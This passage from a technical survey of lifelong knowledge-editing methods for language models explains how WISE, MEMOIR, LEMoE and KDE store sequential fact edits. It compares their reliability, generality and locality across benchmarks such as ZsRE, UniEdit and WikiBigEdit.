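On CounterFact, raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.75 lost 17.8 points on rewordings and gained only 2.8 on neighbourhood prompts, so a low threshold seems better. But CounterFact does not test other facts about the edited subject, where NeuralDB is most likely to make mistakes. In "The UK has its capital in", the model processes "UK" before "capital", so the key may match the prime minister edit, and NeuralDB would then add Burnham's residual.

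Two edits about the same subject may also conflict. The published formula computes the key from only the subject's name and random text before it, so both edits get nearly the same key. NeuralDB returns only one residual per query, which could easily be the wrong one.

Storage grows with every fact. In Llama-3-8B, a key and its residual together take 18,432 numbers, so 100,000 facts take about 1.8 billion, more than a fifth as many as the model has parameters.

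## Adding a side memory inside the model: WISE and MEMOIR

A codebook such as NeuralDB's needs new storage for every fact. WISE and MEMOIR instead write many edits into one extra weight matrix of fixed size and leave the original weights unchanged. The network computes its answers with these extra weights, so an edit may carry over to reworded prompts better than one of GRACE's stored vectors does. But edits that share weights can damage each other.

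### How WISE chooses between two sets of weights

Wang and colleagues designed WISE because earlier editors failed to keep reliability, generality and locality all high over a long sequence of edits, a problem they call the "impossible triangle". WISE first copies $W$, the matrix that turns keys into values, in one feed-forward layer (layer 27 in LLaMA-2-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31). The copy, $W'$, is the side memory. Gradient descent on the new answers changes only $W'$.

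For each query, WISE has to choose between $W$ and $W'$. It takes the query's key $k$ and measures how far apart the two outputs are:

$$s(x) = \|W'k - Wk\| = \|(W' - W)k\|.$$

Before any edits, this routing score is 0 for every query. Each gradient step then adds multiples of the edited prompt's key to the rows of $W'$, so the score tends to rise most for queries with similar keys. WISE also records $\epsilon$, the lowest score that any edited prompt has had so far, and uses it as a threshold:

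$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} W'k & \text{if } s(x) > \epsilon \\ Wk & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a memory has two weights, editing has changed them by $(24, 0)$, and $\epsilon$ is 20. An edited prompt with the key $(1, 0)$ scores 24, and a rewording with the key $(0.9, 0.4)$ scores 21.6, so both use the copy. An unrelated question with the key $(0.1, 1)$ scores 2.4, so it uses the original weights.

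The threshold can only fall, so a single edit with a low score makes it easier for unrelated queries to reach the copy, even if the other edits have high scores.

### The margin loss

WISE does not rely on the scores separating by themselves. While it trains the copy on an edited prompt $x_e$, it also takes an unrelated prompt $x_i$ and adds a margin loss:

$$L_a = \max(0,\, s(x_i) - \alpha) + \max(0,\, \beta - s(x_e)) + \max\big(0,\, \gamma - (s(x_e) - s(x_i))\big).$$

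With the default values $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 10$, the unrelated prompt should score below 5, the edited prompt above 20, and the gap between them should be at least 10. If the edited prompt scores 15 and the unrelated one 7, the loss is $2 + 5 + 2 = 9$. The third term is redundant once the first two reach zero, because the gap is then at least 15.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this loss on LLaMA-2-7B with ZsRE. Removing it lowered locality from 1.00 to 0.93 after one edit and from 1.00 to 0.72 after 1,000. But after 1,000 edits, removing it also raised reliability from 0.77 to 0.84 and generality from 0.72 to 0.79. The same weights have to store the new answers and keep the scores apart, so better routing makes the edits somewhat less accurate.

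The choice of layer matters even more. Editing layer 0, 1 or 31 did not work, and locality fell as low as 0.096 because the router could hardly distinguish edited prompts from unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earliest layers fail because they represent basic grammar, and the last because it controls the output too directly. Editing layer 26 gave about 80% reliability and generality with perfect locality.

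WISE also trains on each edited prompt with random text in front of it, as MEMIT does. Leaving out this text lowered reliability by 0.15 and generality by 0.17 after 1,000 edits.

### Splitting the edits into shards

Training the whole copy on only a few edits can overfit them, while training a small set of weights on many edits makes the edits conflict. WISE tries to limit both problems by dividing the edits, in order of arrival, into $k$ groups called shards. Each shard gets its own version of the side memory and a random mask that limits training to a fraction $\rho$ of the weights.

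A given weight falls into one mask with probability $\rho$ and into two independent masks with probability $\rho^2$. All $k$ masks therefore share, on average, a fraction

$$\rho^k$$

of the weights. The default setting has two shards and a mask ratio of 0.2, so each shard can change 20% of the weights and the two have $0.2^2 = 4\%$ in common. The matrix in LLaMA-2-7B has about 45 million weights. Each shard can change 9 million of them, of which 1.8 million also belong to the other shard, and 64% of the matrix never changes. After 1,000 edits, each shard holds 500.

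Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between masks helps when the shards are later merged. They compared random masks with masks that had no weights in common. With five shards and a mask ratio of 0.2, sharing raised reliability after 1,000 edits from 0.64 to 0.73 and generality from 0.61 to 0.68. With two shards and a ratio of 0.3, the gains were only 0.03 and 0.01. They call the shared weights "anchors" and report that the best settings all had $\rho^k$ close to 0.03. That value cannot fully explain the benefit, because $\rho^k$ is only 0.0003 with five masks at a ratio of 0.2, where sharing helped most. Weights that belong to two or three of the masks probably matter too.

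### Merging the shards

Once every shard is full, WISE combines them into one side memory with Ties-Merge, a published method for merging models. For each shard, it takes the difference from the original weights and proceeds in three steps:

1. It trims the smallest changes to zero.
2. For each weight, it chooses the sign, positive or negative, that has the larger total change behind it.
3. It averages only the changes that have this sign, ignoring zeros and changes in the other direction.

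In the following example, only shard 1 changed the first weight, only shard 2 changed the second, and both changed the third in opposite directions.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Shard 2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Plain average | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.15 |
| Ties-Merge | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

In a test that merged two shards of 50 edits each, Ties-Merge gave a reliability of 0.85 and a generality of 0.81, while a plain weighted average gave 0.63 and 0.61. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicting changes in the shared weights. Another possible cause is that a plain average halves every change that only one shard made. With two masks at a ratio of 0.2, this affects eight out of nine changed weights.

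REPAIR, a later extension of WISE, tries to improve the shards before merging them. According to Fang and colleagues, it monitors each shard's accuracy, retrains the worst one on the edits that failed, and gives shards with a lower training loss more weight in the merge.

### One merged memory or several

The version described so far is WISE-Merge, which keeps a single side memory and merges repeatedly as more edits arrive. WISE-Retrieve instead opens a new side memory when the current one is full and keeps the old ones. It scores every side memory for each query and uses the one with the highest routing score if that score exceeds the threshold. Storage grows with the number of edits, as it does in a codebook.

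Keeping several memories instead of merging them into one helped only slightly. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, WISE-Retrieve averaged 0.73 across reliability, generality and locality, compared with 0.71 for WISE-Merge. When Wang and colleagues sent every query to the correct memory by hand, the average was 0.82, with a reliability of 0.75 and a generality of 0.70.

The gap comes from queries that reach the wrong memory. At 3,000 edits, the highest-scoring memory was the right one only about 60% of the time. If the other 40% of queries did no better than the unedited model, which scores 0.36, reliability and generality would average about $0.6 \times 0.725 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.58$. The actual average was about 0.60, so a misrouted query seems to gain almost nothing from editing. Wang and colleagues think the memories are hard to tell apart because all the edits come from one dataset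 and resemble each other.

To separate the memories better, Wang and colleagues replayed prompts from earlier shards while training a new one and penalised any that scored above $\alpha$. This raised the share of correctly routed queries to 88% and the average of reliability and generality by 8.39%. In their slides on the method, they name retrieval accuracy as the bottleneck of WISE-Retrieve, but reliability was still only 0.75 with perfect routing, so retrieval is not the only limit.

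### Why reliability fades as the memory fills

WISE's locality stays near 1.00 over long sequences because unrelated queries keep using the original weights. Its reliability can still fall, because all the edits in a shard train the same weights and a later edit can overwrite an earlier one.

*Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss directly by testing WISE on its first 50 edits immediately after they were made and again after 3,000 edits. Reliability had fallen by 36% on average and generality by 33%. Both tests used the same edits, so the drop shows that WISE forgot answers it had learned, not just that it learned later ones badly.

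Two edits can blend into one answer. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one edit gives "Swan River" as the body of water at Smith Mountain Dam, and the next gives "Smith River". The edited model then answers the first question with "Smithan River". Xu and colleagues count "Swan River" as the right answer, but both questions ask for the same fact, so one could argue that the later edit should replace the earlier one. "Smithan River" is wrong in either case. Wang and colleagues found similar errors from WISE, such as "Wime Kaurismäki" for the architect "Aki Kaurismäki". Token match still gives such answers partial credit.

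Xu and colleagues' own editor, KDE, keeps WISE's copied matrix and routing score but drops the masks and merging. After each edit, it stores the main directions of the prompt's keys in a cache. During the next edit, it removes the gradient's components along all stored directions. Like AlphaEdit's projection, this leaves the outputs for protected keys almost unchanged, but KDE protects the keys of earlier edits. The protection is approximate because the cache keeps only enough directions to cover 95% of the squared length of each edit's keys.

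The table compares WISE and KDE on ZsRE with LLaMA-2-7B. Each cell gives reliability, generality and locality.

| Edits | WISE | KDE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77, 0.72, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.86, 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.66, 0.63, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.81, 0.89 |
| 3,000 | 0.58, 0.56, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.77, 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.54, 0.53, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.71, 0.85 |

KDE forgets much less. The reliability of its first 50 edits fell by 11% as the total grew from 50 to 3,000 edits. When Xu and colleagues removed the projection, reliability after 1,000 edits dropped from 0.95 to 0.75, close to WISE's 0.77.

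But KDE's cache can also run out of room. The keys in LLaMA-2-7B have 11,008 dimensions, so the cache can hold at most 11,008 independent directions. The first 1,000 edits added an average of nine directions each, which left only about 2,000 for the next 4,000 edits. As free directions run out, the projection removes more of each new gradient, which makes new edits harder to write. This probably contributes to KDE's decline, although Xu and colleagues did not test it.

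The routing loss also takes up capacity. In long runs, KDE applies it only to the first 400 edits and then trains on the new answers alone. Applying it throughout lowered the three scores to 0.70, 0.63 and 0.79. Xu and colleagues report these figures for 2,000 edits in one table and 3,000 in another, so the length of the run is uncertain, but KDE scored higher on all three at either length.

WISE's edits can also fail from the start, rather than being slowly forgotten. In *ForgetBench* (2026), which measures how long edited models remember facts, WISE preserved the model's general abilities, but most of its edits failed immediately, with an edit success of only 0.02 to 0.10.

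### LEMoE: a new expert for each batch

One way to stop later edits from overwriting earlier ones is to freeze each part of the side memory once it holds its edits. *LEMoE* (Wang and Li, 2024) does this with a mixture of experts, in which a router picks one of several small networks for each input.

They first tested an ordinary mixture of four experts on LLaMA-2-7B, with 100 successive batches of ten ZsRE edits. Nearly every batch scored 100% when tested immediately, but the average at the end was about 60%, and some of the earliest batches scored close to zero. The router had also changed during training, so it often sent a prompt to a different expert from the one that had learned it. Shuffling the edits could change the final score by more than 20 points.

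LEMoE adds a new feed-forward network, called an expert, for each batch of edits and freezes the old ones. A router averages the word embeddings of the query, passes the result through a small network and picks the expert whose key vector best matches the output. Replacing this router with a conventional one reduced reliability from 0.82 to 0.70 and generality from 0.59 to 0.43 after 1,000 edits.

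LEMoE also groups similar edits into the same batch, which makes the experts easier to tell apart. This raised reliability by 0.04, but it requires having all the edits before the first batch begins, which isn't possible in real use, where facts change one by one.

After 3,000 edits, LEMoE scored 0.70 for reliability, 0.48 for generality and 1.00 for locality. Wang and Li had enough computing power for only five experts, so they made these edits in a few large batches. The results do not show how well the router would choose among hundreds of experts. Adding a whole network per batch would also take a lot of memory over a long sequence.

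### How MEMOIR spreads edits over one matrix

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, return to a single extra matrix but give each edit its own selection of columns. Their side memory, $W_m$, has the same shape as $W$ and starts at zero. The layer adds its output to that of the original weights:

$$Wk + W_m(m \odot k).$$

Here $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Where the mask is zero, the corresponding column of $W_m$ receives no input and so no gradient. In LLaMA-3-8B, each edit changes 4,096 of the 14,336 columns, or two in seven.

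WISE assigns weights to edits at random and in order of arrival. MEMOIR instead derives the mask from the prompt, so that similar prompts get similar masks. The procedure, which its designers call TopHash, has four steps:

1. Average the key over all tokens of the prompt.
2. Subtract the average key of 100 unrelated prompts, so that entries that are large for every prompt do not dominate.
3. Select the 4,096 largest entries.
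4. Move the selected positions according to a fixed random permutation, the same for every prompt.

For example, a key might have the seven entries $(0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2)$, with a mask that selects two. The two largest entries are the first and the fourth. If the permutation moves position 1 to 6 and position 4 to 3, the edit changes only columns 3 and 6. A rewording whose key also has its two largest entries in positions 1 and 4 gets the same mask.

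The last step looks odd, since it moves the edit away from the entries that identified it. But the amount by which one edit disturbs another depends on the size of the entries as well as on the overlap of the masks. If an edit changes $W_m$ by $\delta(m \odot k)^\top$, the output for another prompt with key $k'$ and mask $m'$ moves by

$$\delta \sum_{j} m_j\, m'_j\, k_j\, k'_j.$$

The permutation usually makes the entries in this sum smaller. Without it, the sum would run over the largest entries of both keys. The masks overlap just as much either way, because every mask goes through the same permutation.

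Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the columns, using 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Locality was 1.00 with all of them.

| Choice of columns | Reliability | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Random each time | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Random, but fixed for each exact prompt | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Largest entries | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| TopHash | 0.94 | 0.85 |

A fixed random mask worked almost perfectly for the exact prompt but failed for rewordings, much like GRACE. Selecting the largest entries made the edits generalise but reduced reliability, and the permutation then recovered most of that loss. Removing step 2 lowered reliability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

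### Recognising rewordings by overlapping masks

MEMOIR stores the mask of every edit. When a query arrives, it computes the query's mask and finds the stored mask that shares the most columns with it. If $m$ is the query's mask, $m^*$ the best match and $N$ the number of columns that each mask selects, the overlap is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j m_j\, m^*_j.$$

An exact repeat of an edited prompt has an overlap of 1, because editing never changes the layers that produce the key. Rewordings of the prompt overlap less, and unrelated prompts overlap least. For LLaMA-3-8B, MEMOIR applies the edit if the overlap $R$ is at least 0.4. Two masks chosen independently at random would share two sevenths of their columns, or about 0.29, so the threshold is not far above chance.

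When MEMOIR finds a match, it uses the stored mask $m^*$ instead of the query's own, so a reworded query uses exactly the columns that hold the edit. If no stored mask overlaps enough with the query's, MEMOIR does not use the side memory. When Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed this matching step and let every query use its own mask, reliability stayed at 0.94, but generality fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and locality from 1.00 to 0.68.

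The stored masks work much like the keys of a codebook, but each takes far less space than a pair of vectors. A mask for LLaMA-3-8B needs 14,336 bits, or about 1.8 kilobytes, so the masks for 15,000 edits would fit in 27 megabytes.

The number of selected columns affects both editing and routing. If too few are selected, there are too few parameters to store the edit, and the masks capture too little of the prompt's meaning. Selecting too many makes edits overwrite each other and makes the masks hard to distinguish, and the masks would all be identical if every edit used all 14,336 columns.

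### How much one matrix can hold

MEMOIR spreads edits out, which reduces overwriting but does not prevent it, because edits still share columns. After 1,000 edits that each use two sevenths of the columns, an average column has been used by about 286 of them. After 1,000 edits, the first 100 still had a reliability of nearly 0.90, compared with 0.71 for AlphaEdit.

MEMOIR's performance declined slowly over longer sequences of edits. It scored 0.92 for reliability, 0.85 for generality and 0.99 for locality after 7,000 ZsRE edits, and 0.87, 0.78 and 0.98 after 15,000. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues acknowledge that editing a single layer may limit how many edits the method can hold, and suggest spreading the memory over several layers.

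A larger memory only postpones the problem. *LadderEdit* (2026) describes a choice between a fixed-size memory, in which new edits compete with old ones, and separate storage for each edit, which grows in proportion to the number of edits. Its method stores edits separately but compresses them, because it prioritizes keeping every edit over keeping each one exactly. This takes 5.2 times less storage than keeping them all in full, and the method still worked after 50,000 edits.

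## How the methods compare as the number of edits grows

Wang and colleagues tested nine editors, including their own WISE, on the same stream of ZsRE questions. Each cell of the table gives the scores for LLaMA-2-7B after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits, in that order.

| Editor | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 0.57, 0.48, 0.30, 0.19 | 0.52, 0.48, 0.27, 0.16 | 0.96, 0.76, 0.23, 0.03 |
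| FT-EWC | 0.96, 0.82, 0.83, 0.76 | 0.95, 0.76, 0.74, 0.69 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.08, 0.08 |
| ROME | 0.85, 0.64, 0.23, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.62, 0.22, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.75, 0.04, 0.00 |
| MEMIT, one by one | 0.84, 0.58, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.81, 0.58, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.99, 0.85, 0.02, 0.02 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 0.84, 0.75, 0.76, 0.69 | 0.81, 0.72, 0.68, 0.65 | 0.99, 0.97, 0.85, 0.62 |
| MEND | 0.95, 0.26, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.93, 0.28, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.28, 0.00, 0.00 |
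| DEFER | 0.68, 0.65, 0.20, 0.03 | 0.58, 0.47, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.56, 0.36, 0.27, 0.74 |
| GRACE | 0.99, 0.96, 0.96, 0.93 | 0.36, 0.16, 0.15, 0.08 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.77 | 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

FT-L and FT-EWC are forms of fine-tuning. FT-L trains a single feed-forward layer and limits how far the weights can move. FT-EWC instead penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier edits and replays ten old edits during editing. DEFER is a simplified version of SERAC. The batch version of MEMIT makes all the edits to the original model at once, so it has an easier task than the others but cannot fix errors as they come in.

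### How the scores fall

After one edit, MEND, ROME and both versions of MEMIT score well on all three measures. After ten edits, MEND scores lower on the edited prompts than the unedited model, which scores 0.36. By 1,000 edits, MEND, ROME and one-by-one MEMIT score at most 0.04 on every measure. These models have lost the new facts, most of the requested answers they gave before editing, and their old answers to unrelated questions.

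FT-EWC still got 76% of the edits right after 1,000 edits, but it changed nearly every unrelated answer from the first edit onward. Its learning rate was 20 times that of FT-L, which may explain much of the damage. With a single edit, FT-L did little harm but learned only slightly more than half of the new answers, and it too collapsed as the number of edits grew.

GRACE keeps the exact edits and leaves unrelated answers unchanged, but its edits rarely carry over to reworded prompts. After 3,000 edits, its reliability was 0.96 and its generality was 0.03.

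WISE slowly loses reliability and generality while locality stays at 1.00. This is a milder failure for users than MEMIT's, because the errors are limited to the edited facts. Batch MEMIT also declines slowly, but all three scores fall, with reliability at 0.58, generality at 0.53 and locality at 0.47 after 3,000 edits.

The same patterns appear on Mistral-7B. After 1,000 edits, GRACE scored 1.00 for reliability, 0.02 for generality and 1.00 for locality. WISE scored 0.70, 0.67 and 1.00, and MEND again fell to zero.

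### From 1,000 to 15,000 edits

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues extended the ZsRE test to 15,000 edits, one at a time, when they introduced MEMOIR. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Editor | 1,000 | 7,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | not tested |
| AlphaEdit | 0.84, 0.77, 0.56 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.00 |
| GRACE | 1.00, 0.37, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.31, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.28, 1.00 |
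| WISE | 0.66, 0.64, 1.00 | 0.59, 0.57, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.41, 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.94, 0.85, 1.00 | 0.92, 0.85, 0.99 | 0.87, 0.78, 0.98 |

AlphaEdit collapses as MEMIT does, but after more edits. Its locality fell sharply before the collapse, from 0.94 at 100 edits to 0.56 at 1,000. Reliability fell only from 0.91 to 0.84 over the same range, so checking only whether the edits had worked would have shown little sign of a problem at 1,000 edits.

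MEMOIR declines in the same way as WISE but far more slowly. It lost seven points of reliability between 1,000 and 15,000 edits, while WISE lost 23. Small differences between columns may be noise, though. WISE's reliability rose from 0.62 after 100 edits to 0.66 after 1,000, and the extra 900 edits are unlikely to have helped it.

### What an average conceals

Both papers also average the three scores, which makes different failures look alike. On LLaMA-2-7B, GRACE's average fell from 0.78 to 0.67 between 1 and 1,000 edits, and WISE's fell from 0.97 to 0.83. The drops are similar in size, but nearly all of GRACE's came from lower generality, while WISE's came about equally from lower reliability and lower generality.

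An editor's average score can even rise while its edits become less reliable. Between 100 and 1,000 edits, DEFER's reliability fell from 0.20 to 0.03, but its average rose from 0.20 to 0.27 because its locality rose from 0.27 to 0.74.

On LLaMA-2-7B, an editor that does nothing would score about 0.36 for both reliability and generality and 1.00 for locality, an average of 0.57. After 1,000 edits, six of the nine editors averaged below that.

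WISE's average of 0.61 after 15,000 edits may be only about three points higher than the unedited model's. In the StableEdit experiments, the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 0.37 for reliability and 0.36 for generality. If those figures also hold here, the unedited model would average 0.58, counting its locality as 1.

GRACE averages 0.76 at the same length, well above WISE. It would be the better choice if users always repeated the edited question word for word. For reworded questions, it does worse than WISE and possibly worse than no editing.

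### When the new answer is a long text

ZsRE answers are usually a few words long. The WISE and MEMOIR papers also test longer edits with SelfCheckGPT, a set of false sentences that GPT-3 wrote about people. Each edit replaces a false sentence with the corresponding one from Wikipedia. The experiments measure reliability by perplexity, where 1 is the best possible score, and do not measure generality because the dataset has no rewordings. Wang and colleagues left out the longest examples, which did not fit in the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

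The next table gives perplexity and locality after 600 edits. The LLaMA-2 results come from the WISE paper and the Llama-3 results from the MEMOIR paper.

| Editor | LLaMA-2-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 104.9, 0.02 | 40,700, 0.02 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 13.5, 0.94 | not tested |
| AlphaEdit | not tested | 8,490, 0.05 |
| GRACE | 9.3, 1.00 | 77.3, 1.00 |
| WISE | 3.1, 0.99 | 3.2, 0.99 |
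| MEMOIR | not tested | 1.25, 1.00 |

Before editing, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 27.4 on these sentences. GRACE is the most reliable editor on ZsRE after 1,000 edits, but here it is clearly behind WISE. Wang and colleagues suggest that GRACE trains too few parameters to store a long passage, since it uses only one vector per edit. AlphaEdit also did worse here than on ZsRE. Its locality on Llama-3 fell from 0.93 after 100 of these edits to 0.05 after 600.

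A third dataset, Temporal, tests whether an edit about a new subject helps the model with naturally occurring text about that subject. GPT-4 wrote the edits, which are short passages about things that emerged after 2019. The edited GPT-J passes if it assigns a high enough probability to real Wikipedia text about the same subject. Without editing, GPT-J passed for 21% of subjects. After 75 edits, it passed for 28% with GRACE, 37% with WISE and 38% with MEMOIR. These gains on natural text were modest, even though all three methods scored at least 96% for reliability on the edits themselves.

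### DEFER is not a fair test of SERAC

The WISE paper tested DEFER but not SERAC, so its results do not show whether SERAC fails over long sequences. An overview table in the paper puts "SERAC/DEFER" in a single row and marks both as generalising badly, but DEFER differs from SERAC in the two respects that matter most.

Unlike SERAC, DEFER does not train on practice edits beforehand. It trains both of its parts during editing, and it uses a single linear layer where SERAC uses a small language model as its counterfactual model. Wang and colleagues attribute SERAC's expected weakness to the small model's limited capacity, but DEFER's failure is weak evidence about how a model of that kind would perform.

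DEFER's results also differ between papers. On Mistral-7B, Wang and colleagues measured reliability of 0.02, generality of 0.02 and locality of 0.67 after 1,000 edits. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues report 0.40, 0.39 and 1.00 for the same model, dataset and number of edits. The unedited Mistral-7B scores 0.39, so their version of DEFER seems to have had no effect, while Wang and colleagues' version damaged the model. The learning rate may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues found that DEFER's original learning rate made training unstable on these models, and they tried three lower ones.

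Chen, Wang and colleagues tested SERAC on UniEdit, their dataset of 311,142 edits drawn from Wikidata and covering 25 subject areas. They trained both of SERAC's networks on UniEdit's training set. UniEdit's generality questions go well beyond rewording the edit. For example, after an edit to record that the meteorite Alkali was discovered in Nevada, the model must give the lowest temperature ever recorded in the place where Alkali was discovered. The locality questions often share a subject, relation or object with the edit.

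The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column subtracts the unedited model's generality.

| Editor | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Gain in generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 | |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 | 17.2 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 | −0.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 | 3.3 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 31.9 |
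| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 | 37.7 |

SERAC had the highest average of the editors, and only IKE generalised better. ROME, AlphaEdit and GRACE barely helped with these questions, although ROME and AlphaEdit do well on simple rewordings. In a further test with sequential edits, SERAC and GRACE were the most stable editors, while AlphaEdit declined and ROME declined most. SERAC's generality stayed strong, while GRACE's stayed close to the unedited model's.

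These results show that SERAC can generalise, but they depend on its training. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained SERAC on a single subject area at a time, its generality fell considerably, though it did better on areas close to the training data, such as biology after training on chemistry. This dependence on training data could also explain why SERAC failed in the 10,000-edit CounterFact test by Liu and colleagues. Someone choosing SERAC needs practice edits that resemble the real ones, and should not rely on the results for DEFER either way.

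### Where MALMEN and IKE fit in

The WISE and MEMOIR tables include neither MALMEN nor IKE, but Li and colleagues tested MALMEN when they introduced RLEdit, making 8,000 ZsRE edits in 400 batches of 20. The table gives percentages for reliability, generality and locality.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 | 5.2, 3.1, 6.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 |
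| AlphaEdit | 86.8, 81.5, 29.1 | 81.2, 73.2, 30.3 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| MALMEN | 9.9, 9.0, 2.1 | 46.6, 42.5, 19.7 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| RLEdit | 89.4, 87.3, 44.8 | 84.4, 79.8, 37.2 | 71.1, 67.4, 27.4 |

MALMEN performs far worse than RLEdit here, although it handled 8,192 simultaneous edits well, so how the edits arrive probably matters more than their number.

The ranking also depends on the model. AlphaEdit is close to RLEdit on Llama-3 and Gemma-2 but scores zero on Mistral, so a comparison on one model is weak evidence about another. On FEVER, the true-or-false dataset, AlphaEdit reached 94.2% reliability on Llama-3 but only 32.7% on Mistral. The Mistral result is worse than guessing, which suggests the damaged model often gave neither of the two permitted answers.

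Li and colleagues did not include GRACE, WISE, SERAC or IKE, so their table compares MALMEN only with other editors that change the original weights. All the hypernetwork methods in the table were trained on practice edits, which MEMIT and AlphaEdit do not use.

For IKE, the UniEdit results are the more useful comparison. IKE had the highest generality with Llama-3.1-8B, but its locality of 80.8% was the lowest of all the methods. That figure may understate IKE's locality, because Chen, Wang and colleagues filled its prompt with randomly chosen examples, which had sharply lowered the neighbourhood score in the original IKE tests. They left IKE out of their sequential test because the basic method does not support a series of edits, so its high scores apply only to single edits. Results for LTE, RECIPE and LightEdit, which add retrieval, better show how the approach performs with thousands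 of edits.

### Half a million changes from Wikidata

ZsRE and CounterFact tell us little about the facts that change in an ordinary month. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built WikiBigEdit to test editors on such changes. It has 506,035 questions with answers, based on changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. An automatic procedure produces them, so the dataset can keep growing:

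1. It compares two snapshots of Wikidata and separates the facts that changed or are new from those that stayed the same.
2. It removes unsuitable entries, such as names longer than five words and cases where one subject and relation have several answers.
3. For each changed fact, it looks for another fact with a similar subject and relation but a different answer. This becomes the locality question.
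4. It joins pairs of changed facts into two-step questions where it can, which works for about 3.9% of them.
5. Language models turn the facts into questions, then write rewordings and versions in the voice of, say, a detective or a pirate.
6. A last check removes questions that give away their own answer or no longer mention the subject and relation.

The resulting dataset is divided into eight steps, each with between 26,790 and 121,754 questions. Thede and colleagues tested five models with about 7 or 8 billion weights on the questions and counted 82% as unsolved, so most of the edits add information the models lack. The models did worse on facts dated 2023 or later and on names that rarely appear in training text.

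WikiBigEdit is a better test of how many real facts an editing method can add than of how well it replaces old ones. Some changes in Wikidata only fill in missing facts. One question, for example, asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who lived about nine hundred years ago, so the method has no outdated answer to replace. Wikidata also often lists former office-holders alongside the current one, so the rule against several answers may exclude some changes like the replacement of a prime minister.

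Thede and colleagues compared editors with two more general approaches. Retrieval looks up relevant facts and puts them in the prompt. Continual fine-tuning, which they combined with weight merging, trains the model on each new set of facts as it arrives. They concluded that the editors transferred poorly to this scale and that both alternatives could do better, even on reliability, generality and locality.

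That conclusion covers the editors available in early 2025. UltraEdit and StableEdit have since kept a reliability of about 70% through 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This answers the objection that editors cannot remain reliable after so many changes. It does not show that they beat retrieval, because Ma and colleagues compared StableEdit only with other editors that change weights. Thede and colleagues note that retrieval is weak on questions that need several linked facts and adds computation to every query.

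### Is the triangle impossible?

Wang and colleagues concluded from their tests of earlier editors that none could achieve reliability, generality and locality together, which they called the "impossible triangle". They argued that the problem depends on where an editor stores its edits, with changes to the weights harming locality and replaced activations harming generality. They presented WISE as a way to achieve all three.

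Later results show that the triangle does not hold for every editor. After 1,000 ZsRE edits, MEMOIR scored 0.94 for reliability, 0.85 for generality and 1.00 for locality on Llama-3, and 0.94, 0.89 and 1.00 on Mistral. Jung and colleagues measured 0.95, 0.95 and 1.00 for LightEdit, which stores its edits as text. HoReN, which uses a codebook as GRACE does, kept all three scores at about 0.9 or higher through 50,000 edits. Where an editor stores its edits therefore does not determine whether it can score well on all three measures.

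The claim was already open to question in 2024, when RECIPE was published with high scores for reliability, generality and locality after 1,000 edits. The WISE paper cites RECIPE but does not test it. Its comparison included no editor with a trained retriever, the kind most likely to contradict the claim.

Still, ZsRE makes it look easier than it is to combine reliability, generality and locality, because its locality questions have little to do with the edits. On WikiBigEdit, where the locality questions closely resemble the edits, HoReN's locality was only 0.63 after 3,000 edits. On UniEdit, none of the editors tested on Llama-3.1-8B scored above 90% on all three measures, even with single edits. The editors with the best generality, IKE and SERAC, had two of the three lowest locality scores.

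By contrast, LightEdit scored above 96% on reliability, generality and locality on RIPE, a dataset about related facts, but its classifier had trained on examples from RIPE. The remaining trade-off between the three therefore looks like a problem of recognising which questions an edit should affect. A more permissive router applies an edit to more rewordings, but also to more questions that merely resemble it. Training on similar questions reduces the overlap between the two.

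### Why scores from different papers cannot be pooled

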